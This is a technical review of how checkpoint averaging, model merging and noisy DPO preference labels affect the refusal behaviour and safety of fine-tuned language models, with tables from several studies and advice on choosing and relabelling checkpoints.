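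A model may lose its refusals sooner than its general ability. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to a chat model's weights. At one noise level the model no longer behaved safely, while its score on ordinary instructions was falling only slowly. An average that has moved away from the checkpoints it combines could therefore do well on capability tests and still be unsafe, so it needs its own safety test.

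### Averages from a single run

Yu and Choi tested averages of checkpoints from a preference-tuning run. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and saved 29 checkpoints. Their "alignment" score gives half its weight to ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, and half to two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

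| Model | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA (two versions) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 55.5 | 32.4 / 51.0 | 48.6 |
| Plain average of five checkpoints | 55.5 | 33.5 / 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Best loss-weighted average of the same five | 55.4 | 34.5 / 51.4 | 49.2 |

The best average beats the final checkpoint by about 0.6 points, all of it from TruthfulQA. Half of that gain comes from plain averaging and half from the loss weights. Yu and Choi tried many averages on the same questions and this one scored highest, so some of its lead is probably selection bias. When they repeated the tests on different hardware, the final checkpoint's score changed by about 0.3 points, half as much as the gain. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that averaging a run's checkpoints will make the model safer.

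Kim and colleagues did measure responses to harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, two ordinary instruction datasets, and tested it on 520 harmful prompts. They compared a standard training set-up, a set-up with better choices of learning rate, batch size and other settings, and their moving average. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot":

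| Training | Unsafe after Dolly (%) | Unsafe after Alpaca (%) | Usefulness after Dolly (1–10) | Usefulness after Alpaca (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 15.96 | 18.46 | 4.46 | 4.98 |
| Better settings | 4.62 | 8.08 | 4.89 | 4.67 |
| Moving average | 2.70 | 3.08 | 4.33 | 5.38 |

Better settings alone account for most of the improvement on both datasets. On Dolly, the moving average removes only another 1.9 points, or ten answers, which could be chance. On Alpaca it removes 5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The list of phrases is crude because it includes "illegal" and "OpenAI", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. But the three methods rank in the same order when GPT-4o rates the same models' answers for harm from 1 to 5.

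Ordinary moving averages probably don't explain the result. With the paper's formula and η = 0.25, the value that matches its main results, the newest weights make up 75% of the average and the previous step's weights make up another 19%. After ten steps, the original chat model's share is about one in a million. The average should be almost identical to the latest checkpoint, so it couldn't preserve much of the original model's safety.

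Raising η from 0.25 to 0.4 should also make almost no difference. Yet Kim and colleagues report that it lowered the unsafe rate from 2.70% to zero and the usefulness score from 4.33 to 3.29. Both changes would make sense if the training code pulled the weights back towards the original chat model at every step, but the formula doesn't describe that. The experiment is therefore better evidence for staying close to a safe starting model than for averaging recent checkpoints. Kim and colleagues also appear to have compared the values of η on the same harmful prompts used for the main results, which would make the 2.70% figure somewhat too low.

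### Mixing in a safer model

Interpolation keeps a fixed share of the safe model, so there is a clearer reason to expect it to work. But the safe model hasn't learned the task, so a larger share of it can undo the fine-tuning.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to limit this loss by merging only some layers. They fine-tune a chat model on the task with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They also fine-tune a second copy on up to 2,500 examples of harmful requests with safe answers. The procedure for combining the two copies has three steps:

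1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. Call the difference *V*. It represents the direction in which post-training moved that layer.
2. Project the task update onto *V* and measure the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. A low value means that the update points mostly away from what post-training taught.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace the task update with α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

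The best results came from α between 0.6 and 0.9, so the safety update gets only a 10% to 40% share in the layers that change. The best threshold for each model was between 0.65 and 0.75. The method doesn't guarantee that *V* represents safety specifically, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K maths problems and tested them on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests:

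| Chat model | Unsafe before fine-tuning (%) | Unsafe after fine-tuning (%) | Unsafe after SafeMERGE (%) | Maths accuracy, fine-tuned to merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 to 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 to 78.5 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 to 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 to 78.4 |

Merging removed most or all of the harm that fine-tuning had added and barely reduced accuracy. Three of the four merged models were safer than the original chat model, which is possible because the safety-tuned copies were safer than the originals.

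The Llama-3.1 result also shows that a merged model's unsafe rate can be far from the weighted mean of its members' rates. The safety-tuned copy had an unsafe rate of 6.3%. With shares of 0.8 for the task model and 0.2 for the safety-tuned copy, the weighted mean would be 23.9%, but the merged model's rate was 8.8%. Farn and colleagues found a different merged Llama-3.1 model that was safer than both of its members.

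Djuhera and colleagues also compared SafeMERGE with a whole-model merge based on the method of Farn and colleagues. For Qwen-2.5, the whole-model merge gave 17.7% unsafe answers and 65.7% maths accuracy, both much worse than SafeMERGE. This isn't a fair test of interpolation, because the whole-model merge used the original chat model, which gave 14.2% unsafe answers, while SafeMERGE used a copy tuned to give 5.8%. Djuhera and colleagues also write the whole-model merge as the fine-tuned weights plus half the chat model's weights, so the coefficients add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

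Raising SafeMERGE's threshold until it merges every layer gives a better comparison. That made the models safer but less accurate, so selecting layers seems to help mainly by preserving task skill. Djuhera and colleagues tuned the threshold and shares on the same two tests in the table, which probably makes the merged models look slightly better than they are. Their benchmarks for general ability don't measure over-refusal, so a developer would have to check that separately.

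### When a merge loses a skill

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, describe a merge that would pass a refusal test but had lost another safety skill. They fine-tuned two copies of the chat model Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. They then merged the two in four ways, each time in equal shares.

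Linear merging is the plain average. SLERP follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. TIES drops small weight changes and, where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps the direction with the larger total change. DARE-TIES first deletes some of the changes at random and scales up the rest. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses jailbreaks | Declines harmless prompts |
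|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

If a merge scored the average of its members, the linear merge would grade 38.9% of prompts correctly and refuse 44.4% of jailbreaks. Instead, it kept nearly all the refusal ability but lost most of the grading accuracy. Every merge graded less accurately than random guessing among the four grades, which would be right 25% of the time.

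Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference in size between the two sets of weight changes. The refusal model trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal training changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training did. The two sets of changes were almost at right angles to each other, so they didn't directly cancel out. But TIES and DARE-TIES give large changes more influence, and even in a plain average the larger changes can push the model's answers towards refusal.

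The size of the changes probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, its changes became much smaller, but the linear merge still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES graded 20.0% correctly but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The smaller dataset also produced a weaker refusal model, which refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. The study covers only one small model and one pair of skills, and it didn't test merges with unequal shares, which might have kept more of both skills.

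Plain averaging can also weaken safety itself. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, merged versions of Llama-3 8B, including an instruction-tuned model, a safety-trained one and specialists in other tasks. They measured how often each model produced toxic text:

| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Instruction-following score |
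|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 18.4 | 78.2 |
| Safety-trained | 6.1 | 74.6 |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8 | 82.4 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1 | 83.1 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 |

The four original models have a mean toxicity rate of 18.6%, but the model made by plain averaging has a rate of 22.7%, close to the specialists'. Judged only by its instruction-following score, the merge would seem to have worked well.

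AlignMerge, the method that Roy and colleagues propose, searches for merged weights that keep a penalty low. The penalty has three parts:

L = L_geo + λ_align·L_align + λ_bud·L_bud.

L_geo measures the distance from the original models, giving more importance to weights that strongly affect the output. L_align penalises changes in the directions that matter most on safety examples. L_bud applies if an alignment score falls below a floor, such as 95% of the instruction-tuned model's score. The toxicity rate was 14.7% without L_align and 13.9% without L_bud, so both seem to help.

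Roy and colleagues also report a high score on an alignment index, but AlignMerge optimises that index, so the toxicity rate is better evidence. In the same comparison, SafeMERGE had a toxicity rate of 11.8%. However, Roy and colleagues describe SafeMERGE as choosing either the task update or the safety update for each layer, whereas Djuhera and colleagues mix the two. The gap between 11.8% and 8.3% may therefore partly reflect a difference in implementation. The safety-trained model is still less toxic than any merge, so a developer who doesn't need the specialists' skills could release it instead.

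As early as 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found, according to Choudhary and colleagues' summary, that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. In SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues produced a merge that behaved well even though one of its two members was much less safe than the other. They used a partner trained specifically to be safe and adjusted its share until the merge behaved well. An equal average of whatever models are available has no such partner and no adjustment of shares.

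### Whether averaging changes the ranking

Averaging can reverse an order. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned chat models and tested them on AdvBench's harmful requests before and after merging each with its own original. These are two of their models, with unsafe rates in per cent:

| Model | Fine-tuned | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 4.75 | 4.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.06 | 0.32 |

Gemma looks far safer than Llama before merging, but afterwards it gives unsafe answers about 14 times as often. The final gap of 4.2 points is several standard errors on AdvBench's 520 prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who ruled out Llama based on its fine-tuned score would have missed the safer merged model.

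Kim and colleagues' figures contain a complete reversal among three models. They fine-tuned each on Dolly, with and without the moving average, and measured harmful continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Standard fine-tuning (%) | Moving average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 5.66 | 3.07 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.84 | 0.71 |
| Phi 3B | 9.43 | 0.47 |

Averaging reverses the ranking (tau is −1), moving Llama from first to last. Judging by the percentages, there were about 420 prompts, enough to make the reversal between Llama and Phi fairly convincing, but Qwen and Phi are too close after averaging to rank. Llama and Phi also swap places on two of the other three sets of harmful prompts, though only about a point separates them after averaging. On the fourth set, which consists of jailbreaks, all three models keep their order, and Llama still leads Phi by 12 points.

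The SafeMERGE results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Qwen-2.5 was the safest of the four models after maths training but the least safe after merging. Llama-3.1 was the least safe after training, and Llama-2 was the safest after merging. The tau between the two rankings is −0.33. However, the merged models are all within 2.6 points of each other, so chance could account for much of the new order.

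The safest merging method also varies with the models and the data, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one pair of models will be best for another. Choudhary and colleagues compared four methods, and the model merged with DARE-TIES refused the most jailbreaks with the full refusal dataset but the fewest with the smaller one. For models fine-tuned on maths, Djuhera and colleagues found that TIES produced a safer merge than linear averaging with Llama-2 (5.8% unsafe against 7.5%) but a less safe one with Qwen-2 (15.8% against 8.2%).

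All of these reversals involve different models or merging methods. None of the studies ranks neighbouring checkpoints or repeated runs of one model for safety, averages each with the same safe partner, and then ranks them again. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than a Llama and a Gemma model, so their order may change less. But their safety scores tend to be closer together, so a smaller effect would be enough to change which one ranks safest.

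### When to average and when to pick

Interpolating with a safer model makes most sense when fine-tuning has taught a useful skill but weakened refusals, and the developer still has the original chat model. The developer should first try a lower learning rate or a larger batch, since better settings removed most of the damage in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Some datasets cause almost no damage, which leaves little for averaging to repair. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on ORCA, another instruction dataset, its unsafe rate was between 0.0% and 0.2%.

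Averaging neighbouring checkpoints from one run takes little compute and may improve capability slightly. The LFM2, Nemotron and Olmo 3 teams all used some form of averaging. If the checkpoints being averaged are close together and all pass the safety limits comfortably, the average will probably pass too. If the average is made before post-training, its safety score has the same weaknesses as any other early score.

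Picking a single checkpoint is better than averaging when one candidate already meets every limit, when a checkpoint that would go into the average has a serious safety problem, or when the checkpoints have different skills that the product needs. It is also safer when the models didn't start from the same weights.

A developer who intends to average should merge each serious candidate with the safe model and compare the results, rather than first eliminating candidates by their individual safety scores. Farn and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model would have failed almost any limit on those scores, yet it produced the safer merge. Two or three values of λ are enough to start with, since merging takes little computing and most of the effort goes into testing.

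The developer also has to limit how many averages to try. Ten checkpoints allow 1,013 equal-weight averages of two or more of them, and unequal weights allow many more, so selection bias could be large. If the developer fixes a rule in advance, such as averaging the last five checkpoints, there is only one average to test. The developer can then compare it with the best single checkpoint on new prompts that include harmless requests and test every skill the product needs, and release the single checkpoint unless the average is clearly better.

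## What wrong preference labels do to training and to the choice

DPO trains a model on preference labels, and developers can also hold some labels back and choose the checkpoint that agrees with them most often. Wrong labels can therefore make a checkpoint less safe or lead developers to choose the wrong one.

A label is wrong when it ranks the worse of two answers above the better one, for example instructions for making a poison above a refusal. The share of wrong labels is the flip rate, ε. In the simplest model of label noise, every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, whatever the prompt and answers contain. Errors concentrated in one topic have very different effects from errors spread evenly across topics.

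### What DPO learns from random flips

For each pair of answers, DPO calculates a margin:

s = β × [ln(π(better)/π(worse)) − ln(π_ref(better)/π_ref(worse))].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from the frozen reference model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. A positive margin means that training has moved the model towards the better answer. The loss for the pair is

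ℓ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)),

which keeps falling as the margin grows. With perfect labels, DPO can always lower the loss by pushing the two answers further apart.

Now suppose that some labels are wrong, and let *s* be the margin in favour of the answer that really is better. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, which gives a loss of ℓ(s), and wrong with probability ε, which gives ℓ(−s). The expected loss is

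(1 − ε)ℓ(s) + εℓ(−s).

Its slope is −(1 − ε)/(1 + e^s) + ε/(1 + e^(−s)). Setting this to zero gives e^s = (1 − ε)/ε, so the best margin is

s = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

| Flip rate | Best margin | Initial push towards the better answer, compared with clean labels | Change in the odds of the better answer at the best margin, for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% | 3.5 billion times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% | 1 million times |
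| 30% | 0.85 | 40% | 4,800 times |

The odds change so much because they apply to whole answers, where small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens multiply together. Even with 30% of labels flipped, the best margin still strongly favours the better answer. Random flips therefore weaken what DPO learns but don't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and there is enough data.

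The third column comes from the slope at *s* = 0, where training starts. A short run may end long before it reaches the best margin, and then the shallower slope matters more than the limit on the margin.

### Why limited data makes flips more harmful

The derivation treats each pair as if many people had labelled it independently. If a pair's only label is wrong, no correct label for that pair balances it. The model can still learn the right answer from similar pairs, but it may memorize the error if it trains for long enough.

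The DPO loss encourages this because it weights each pair's gradient by 1/(1 + e^s), where *s* is now the margin in the direction of the label. Once the model has learned the general pattern, correctly labelled pairs have large positive margins and small weights, while wrongly labelled pairs have negative margins and large weights. If 10% of labels are wrong and the margins are 2.2 and −2.2, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the wrongly labelled 10% of pairs have the same total weight as the other 90%.

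Liu and colleagues derive a similar result for gradient energy, the sum of the squared gradients. The mislabeled tenth of the pairs would contribute nine times as much of it as the rest. When they ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B for three passes through the data, gradient energy became concentrated in a small part of each batch, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. Some of the pairs with high gradient energy were probably correctly labeled but hard, since hard pairs also have low margins. Still, the result is a reason to limit the number of passes when the labels are doubtful.

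More data helps, but the amount needed rises quickly with the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows, for a simplified class of models, that at a flip rate of ε, training with a loss corrected for random flips requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

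*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds the same dependence on the flip rate for ordinary preference methods, including DPO. Its theory covers the early part of training and treats the model's internal representations of the prompts as two clusters, one for each preferred response. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly even at high flip rates. The flip rate it can tolerate approaches 50% as the number of pairs *N* grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to √(log N/N). If the clusters overlap, the model needs far more pairs. Close to a flip rate of 50%, its error rate rises roughly linearly towards 50%.

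They trained each of their Llama models on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, using different flip rates. The distance between the clusters was 3.3 for a 3-billion-parameter base model, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Wrong labels hurt the instruction-tuned model least and the smallest model most. The same noisy labels can therefore reduce the accuracy of two candidate checkpoints by different amounts, which could change which one is more accurate. The experiment measured whether the models could tell preferred responses from rejected ones, so it is only indirect evidence about how they handle harmful requests.

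### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Conservative DPO (cDPO), proposed by Eric Mitchell in 2023, treats every label as possibly wrong:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)ℓ(s) + εℓ(−s).

This is the same formula as the expected loss above, but cDPO applies it deliberately to each pair, with *s* measured in the direction of the label. The developer chooses ε, and the loss discourages margins above ln((1 − ε)/ε). This limits how strongly the model can memorize a single wrong label.

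However, cDPO adds uncertainty to labels that are already noisy. If cDPO is set to the labels' true flip rate, ε, its average loss equals that of plain DPO with a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε). A true flip rate of 20% then has the same effect as one of 32% under plain DPO, so the model learns less from the correct labels too.

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

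L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)ℓ(s) − εℓ(−s)]/(1 − 2ε).

It assumes that flips are random and that the developer knows the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the loss is [0.8ℓ(s) − 0.2ℓ(−s)]/0.6. If *s* is again the margin for the better answer, averaging over the 80% of labels that are right and the 20% that are wrong cancels the terms in ℓ(−s), since −0.16 + 0.16 = 0. The coefficients of ℓ(s) sum to 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60, and dividing by 0.6 leaves ℓ(s), the loss for clean labels.

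This holds only on average. On each pair, rDPO pushes the model toward the label harder than DPO does, even when the label is wrong. The extra weight is ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, and it stays the same as the margin grows. rDPO therefore relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a simple task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They took the true preferences from a sentiment classifier and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. cDPO's poor result makes sense because the doubt it adds raises the 40% flip rate to an effective 48%. But the test suited rDPO very well, since the flips were random and the researchers knew the exact rate.

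The noise also made scores vary much more between checkpoints of the DPO run. They were 0.93 at step 200, 0.72 at step 400 and 0.88 at step 600, compared with 0.99 at all three steps with clean labels. Choosing a checkpoint within a run may therefore matter more when the labels are poor.

Dr.DPO (distributionally robust DPO) reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss, which in a partly trained model are more likely to have wrong labels. It doesn't need a flip rate, but it may also learn less from pairs that are correctly labeled but hard.

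CompassDPO, from Liu and colleagues, makes two changes to DPO. After the first 30% of training, it picks the few pairs in each batch whose labels most strongly contradict the model, and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. It also softens the largest losses. Discarding every pair that the model gets wrong would be a mistake. When Liu and colleagues removed the high-loss pairs from the loss, the model became slightly safer, but it refused more harmless requests and did worse on general tests.

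### Six methods at four flip rates

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 26,900 training pairs. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels at random, trained Pythia-2.8B on the result, and tested each model on 798 prompts. The methods included IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared one. MD-Judge gave these unsafe rates, in per cent:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
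|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| rDPO | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| cDPO | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| IPO | 61.7 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Every method gets worse as the flip rate rises. The untrained base model had an unsafe rate of 73.3%. DPO lowered it by 16.2 points with no added flips, but by only 4.3 points with 30% of labels flipped. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, DPO kept 77%, 43% and 26% of its original improvement. The initial push towards the better answer falls to 80%, 60% and 40% at those rates, so DPO lost somewhat more of its improvement than this simple calculation would suggest. Memorization probably contributed little to the loss, because each model saw each pair only once.

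CompassDPO ranks first and Dr.DPO second at every flip rate, but the order of the other four methods changes. Kendall's tau between the rankings at 0% and 30% is 0.60. For instance, DPO falls from third to fifth and rDPO rises from fourth to third. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since the difference between two of these unsafe rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The clearest difference is rDPO's 5.4-point lead over DPO at a flip rate of 20%. Under the second judge, Nemotron Safety Guard, CompassDPO and Dr.DPO also rank first and second at every flip rate, but the other four are ordered differently.

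Noise also widened the gap between the two leaders from 4 to 10 points, which made the choice between them more important. The choice of method mattered more than the number of flipped labels, since Dr.DPO with 30% of its labels flipped was much safer than plain DPO with none.

Several things limit how far this result applies:

- Each figure again comes from a single training run. Of the four base models compared earlier, Pythia-2.8B was also the least safe after plain DPO.
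- Liu and colleagues don't give the ε they used for cDPO and rDPO, which may not have matched the real flip rates.
- They examined CompassDPO's settings on the same model and test prompts, so selection bias may slightly favour it.
- The experiment didn't measure over-refusal. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO declined more harmless prompts than DPO did, and Dr.DPO declined even more, so part of their lead may come from over-refusal.

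### How many real labels are wrong

The flip rate in real preference datasets is unknown. Im and Li cite earlier estimates that 25 to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy. Such estimates come from checking the labels with a model, which also makes mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

Suppose that the model's mistakes are independent of the errors in the labels. If it is wrong on a share *b* of pairs, it will disagree with the labels on a share

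ε(1 − b) + (1 − ε)b.

A 25% disagreement rate between the model and the labels implies a flip rate of 19% if the model is wrong on 10% of pairs, but only 8% if it is wrong on 20%. The calculation can also underestimate the flip rate, because a model trained on the same labels may have learned some of their errors and will agree with those.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO on HH-RLHF with assumed flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. The held-out labels also contain errors, so 10% is a useful setting for rDPO rather than a measurement of the flip rate.

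Many pairs may have no clearly better answer. To get a cleaner version of UltraFeedback for their experiments in *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed pairs whose two answers scored within half a point of each other, which were 31% of the training pairs. A "wrong" label does little harm if the two answers are about equally good, but a label that prefers dangerous instructions to a refusal does much more. Two datasets with the same flip rate can therefore have very different effects on safety.

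### When the errors follow a pattern

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when the answers are long or hard to follow. Xu, Ye and colleagues simulated this by flipping labels according to features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. Similar pairs therefore tended to have the same error. They trained Pythia-1B on the results and measured how often it preferred the better answer in a test set with no added flips. These are the results for UltraFeedback, in per cent:

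| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

At a flip rate of 40%, DPO and cDPO do only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and rDPO does slightly worse, though possibly by chance. With random flips at the same rate, a model trained with rDPO wrote film reviews as good as those from a model trained on clean labels. The tasks are very different, but the contrast fits the theory. When most labels for one kind of pair are wrong, rDPO's stronger push moves the model further in the wrong direction on those pairs.

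FA-DPO, a method from Xu, Ye and colleagues, estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. It first trains the language model for a while, then alternates between improving the model and improving the estimates. If the estimated probability for a pair is above 50%, the method can train the model on the opposite label.

FA-DPO's good results come from favourable conditions. The researchers created the flipped labels with a logistic model of the pair's features, and FA-DPO detects them with the same type of model, though with fewer features. Real errors may follow patterns that length and similar features don't capture. FA-DPO also needs the language model to have learned the right preference from other pairs, which is unlikely if nearly every label on a subject is wrong.

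Accuracy on preference pairs can also be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. On HH_Golden, a dataset where the better answers are much easier to recognize, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate against the SFT model, as scored by a judge, fell from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, flipping 40% of the labels left accuracy close to chance, but the win rate was 64%, almost as high as the 67% without added flips. A developer choosing between checkpoints should therefore test the checkpoints' answers as well as their accuracy on pairs.

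### Choosing a checkpoint with randomly flipped labels

Suppose a developer scores each checkpoint by the share of held-out pairs on which its margin favours the answer marked as better. Let *a* be the share on which it favours the answer that really is better. The checkpoint agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured agreement is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

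At a flip rate of 20%, a checkpoint with a true agreement of 90% scores 74.0%, and one with 87% scores 72.2%. The better checkpoint still has the higher expected score, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. The scores are also closer to 50%, where they vary more by chance. The next table shows how many more labels the developer needs to detect the difference just as reliably. The last column assumes that both checkpoints answer the same pairs and disagree on 10% of them.

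| Flip rate | Measured agreement | Gap (points) | Labels needed, separate pairs | Labels needed, shared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% and 87.0% | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 82.0% and 79.6% | 2.4 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74.0% and 72.2% | 1.8 | 5.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66.0% and 64.8% | 1.2 | 13.9 times | 6.3 times |

By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 1,800 clean labels per checkpoint if the checkpoints are scored on separate pairs, or 9,500 if 20% of the labels are flipped. If both checkpoints are scored on the same pairs, it requires about 860 clean labels, or 2,400 at the same flip rate. Sharing pairs helps because a wrong label affects both checkpoints equally whenever they agree with each other.

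The formula also implies that, at a flip rate of 20%, even a perfect checkpoint can be expected to agree with only 80% of the labels. A score well above that means the checkpoint has learned some of the errors.

### How one reversed topic can change the winner

With a patterned error, the worse checkpoint can win. Imagine 100 held-out pairs, of which 20 concern one topic, say medicines. The labelers preferred the more detailed answer to every question about medicines, even though in each case the details were dangerous. All 20 labels are therefore wrong, and the other 80 are right. Two checkpoints compare as follows:

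| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer, ordinary pairs (of 80) | 75 | 76 |
| Prefers the better answer, medicines (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
| True total | 93 | 82 |
| Agrees with the labels, medicines (of 20) | 2 | 14 |
| Measured total | 77 | 90 |

Checkpoint A is 11 points better than the other checkpoint but scores 13 points lower. The overall flip rate is 20%, the same as in the example of random flips, where the better checkpoint kept its lead. As with a biased judge, a larger test wouldn't correct the ranking.

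Suppose A's true lead is *T* pairs in the topic with reversed labels and *E* pairs elsewhere. Its true overall lead is *E* + *T*, but its measured lead is *E* − *T*. Here *T* is 12 and *E* is −1, so the true lead is 11 and the measured lead is −13. The measured order is wrong whenever *T* is larger than *E* in size, so reversed labels in even a small topic can reverse the order if the checkpoints are close on the other pairs.

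A labeling error is hard to notice when the same labelers produced both the training and validation data. Suppose a model learns from the labelers to prefer dangerous answers about medicines during a DPO run. Validation agreement rises from 77% at an early checkpoint to 90% at a later one, and the run looks like a success. Splitting the data at random into training and validation sets protects against memorizing individual pairs, but not against this error, because both sets contain it.

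Correcting for random flips doesn't help either. Solving the earlier formula for the true agreement gives (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 95% for A and (0.90 − 0.2)/0.6 = 117% for B. B's impossible figure is at least a sign that the errors aren't random, but the developer can calculate it only with an independent estimate of the flip rate.

### What to relabel first

It makes sense to first check the labels on validation pairs where the leading checkpoints disagree. If two checkpoints agree on a pair, its label doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy, because both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 10% of 1,000 pairs, relabelling those 100 correctly gives the same difference as relabelling all 1,000. In the medicines example, A and B disagree on between 13 and 25 of the 100 pairs, and correct labels for those would show A's 11-point lead. This works whether the label errors are random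 or patterned.

The new labelers should be independent of the first group and shouldn't see the original labels or know which checkpoint prefers which answer. If they share the first group's misunderstanding, they will repeat its errors. For safety data, they also need clear rules about which answers are dangerous and expert help with subjects such as medicine.

Next, the developer should relabel a few randomly chosen training pairs from every topic. Ten pairs are enough to expose a topic in which all the labels are wrong, because if 20% of labels were flipped at random, eight or more of the ten would be wrong in only about one sample in 13,000. Detecting a smaller excess of errors takes a larger sample. The developer should start with topics where a wrong answer could do serious harm, even if they make up little of the data.

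After that, a model can help to find individual errors in the rest of the training set. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to do this for data that a language model has labelled:

1. Train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, on the existing labels.
2. For each pair, subtract the score of the answer marked as worse from the score of the one marked as better, and rank the pairs by the result.
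3. Reverse the labels of the pairs with the most negative results, where the reward model most strongly contradicts the label.
4. Send the next pairs in the ranking to people, and combine their labels with those of the pairs that the reward model finds most consistent.
5. Train a new reward model on the improved data and repeat.

They report that this matched the quality of full human labelling on HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, using 6 to 7% of the human labels. A developer working on safety data might prefer to have people check the pairs in step 3 as well, since there are few of them and an automatic reversal could be wrong.

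Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that labels contradicting the model are worth checking. In the CompassDPO run on Llama-3.2-3B, the labels on 1,469 training pairs contradicted the model strongly enough for the method to mix in the opposite label. A separate reward model's ranking also contradicted the original label on 1,328 of them, or 90%. This doesn't prove the labels are wrong, but it narrows the search for errors to about 5% of the dataset.

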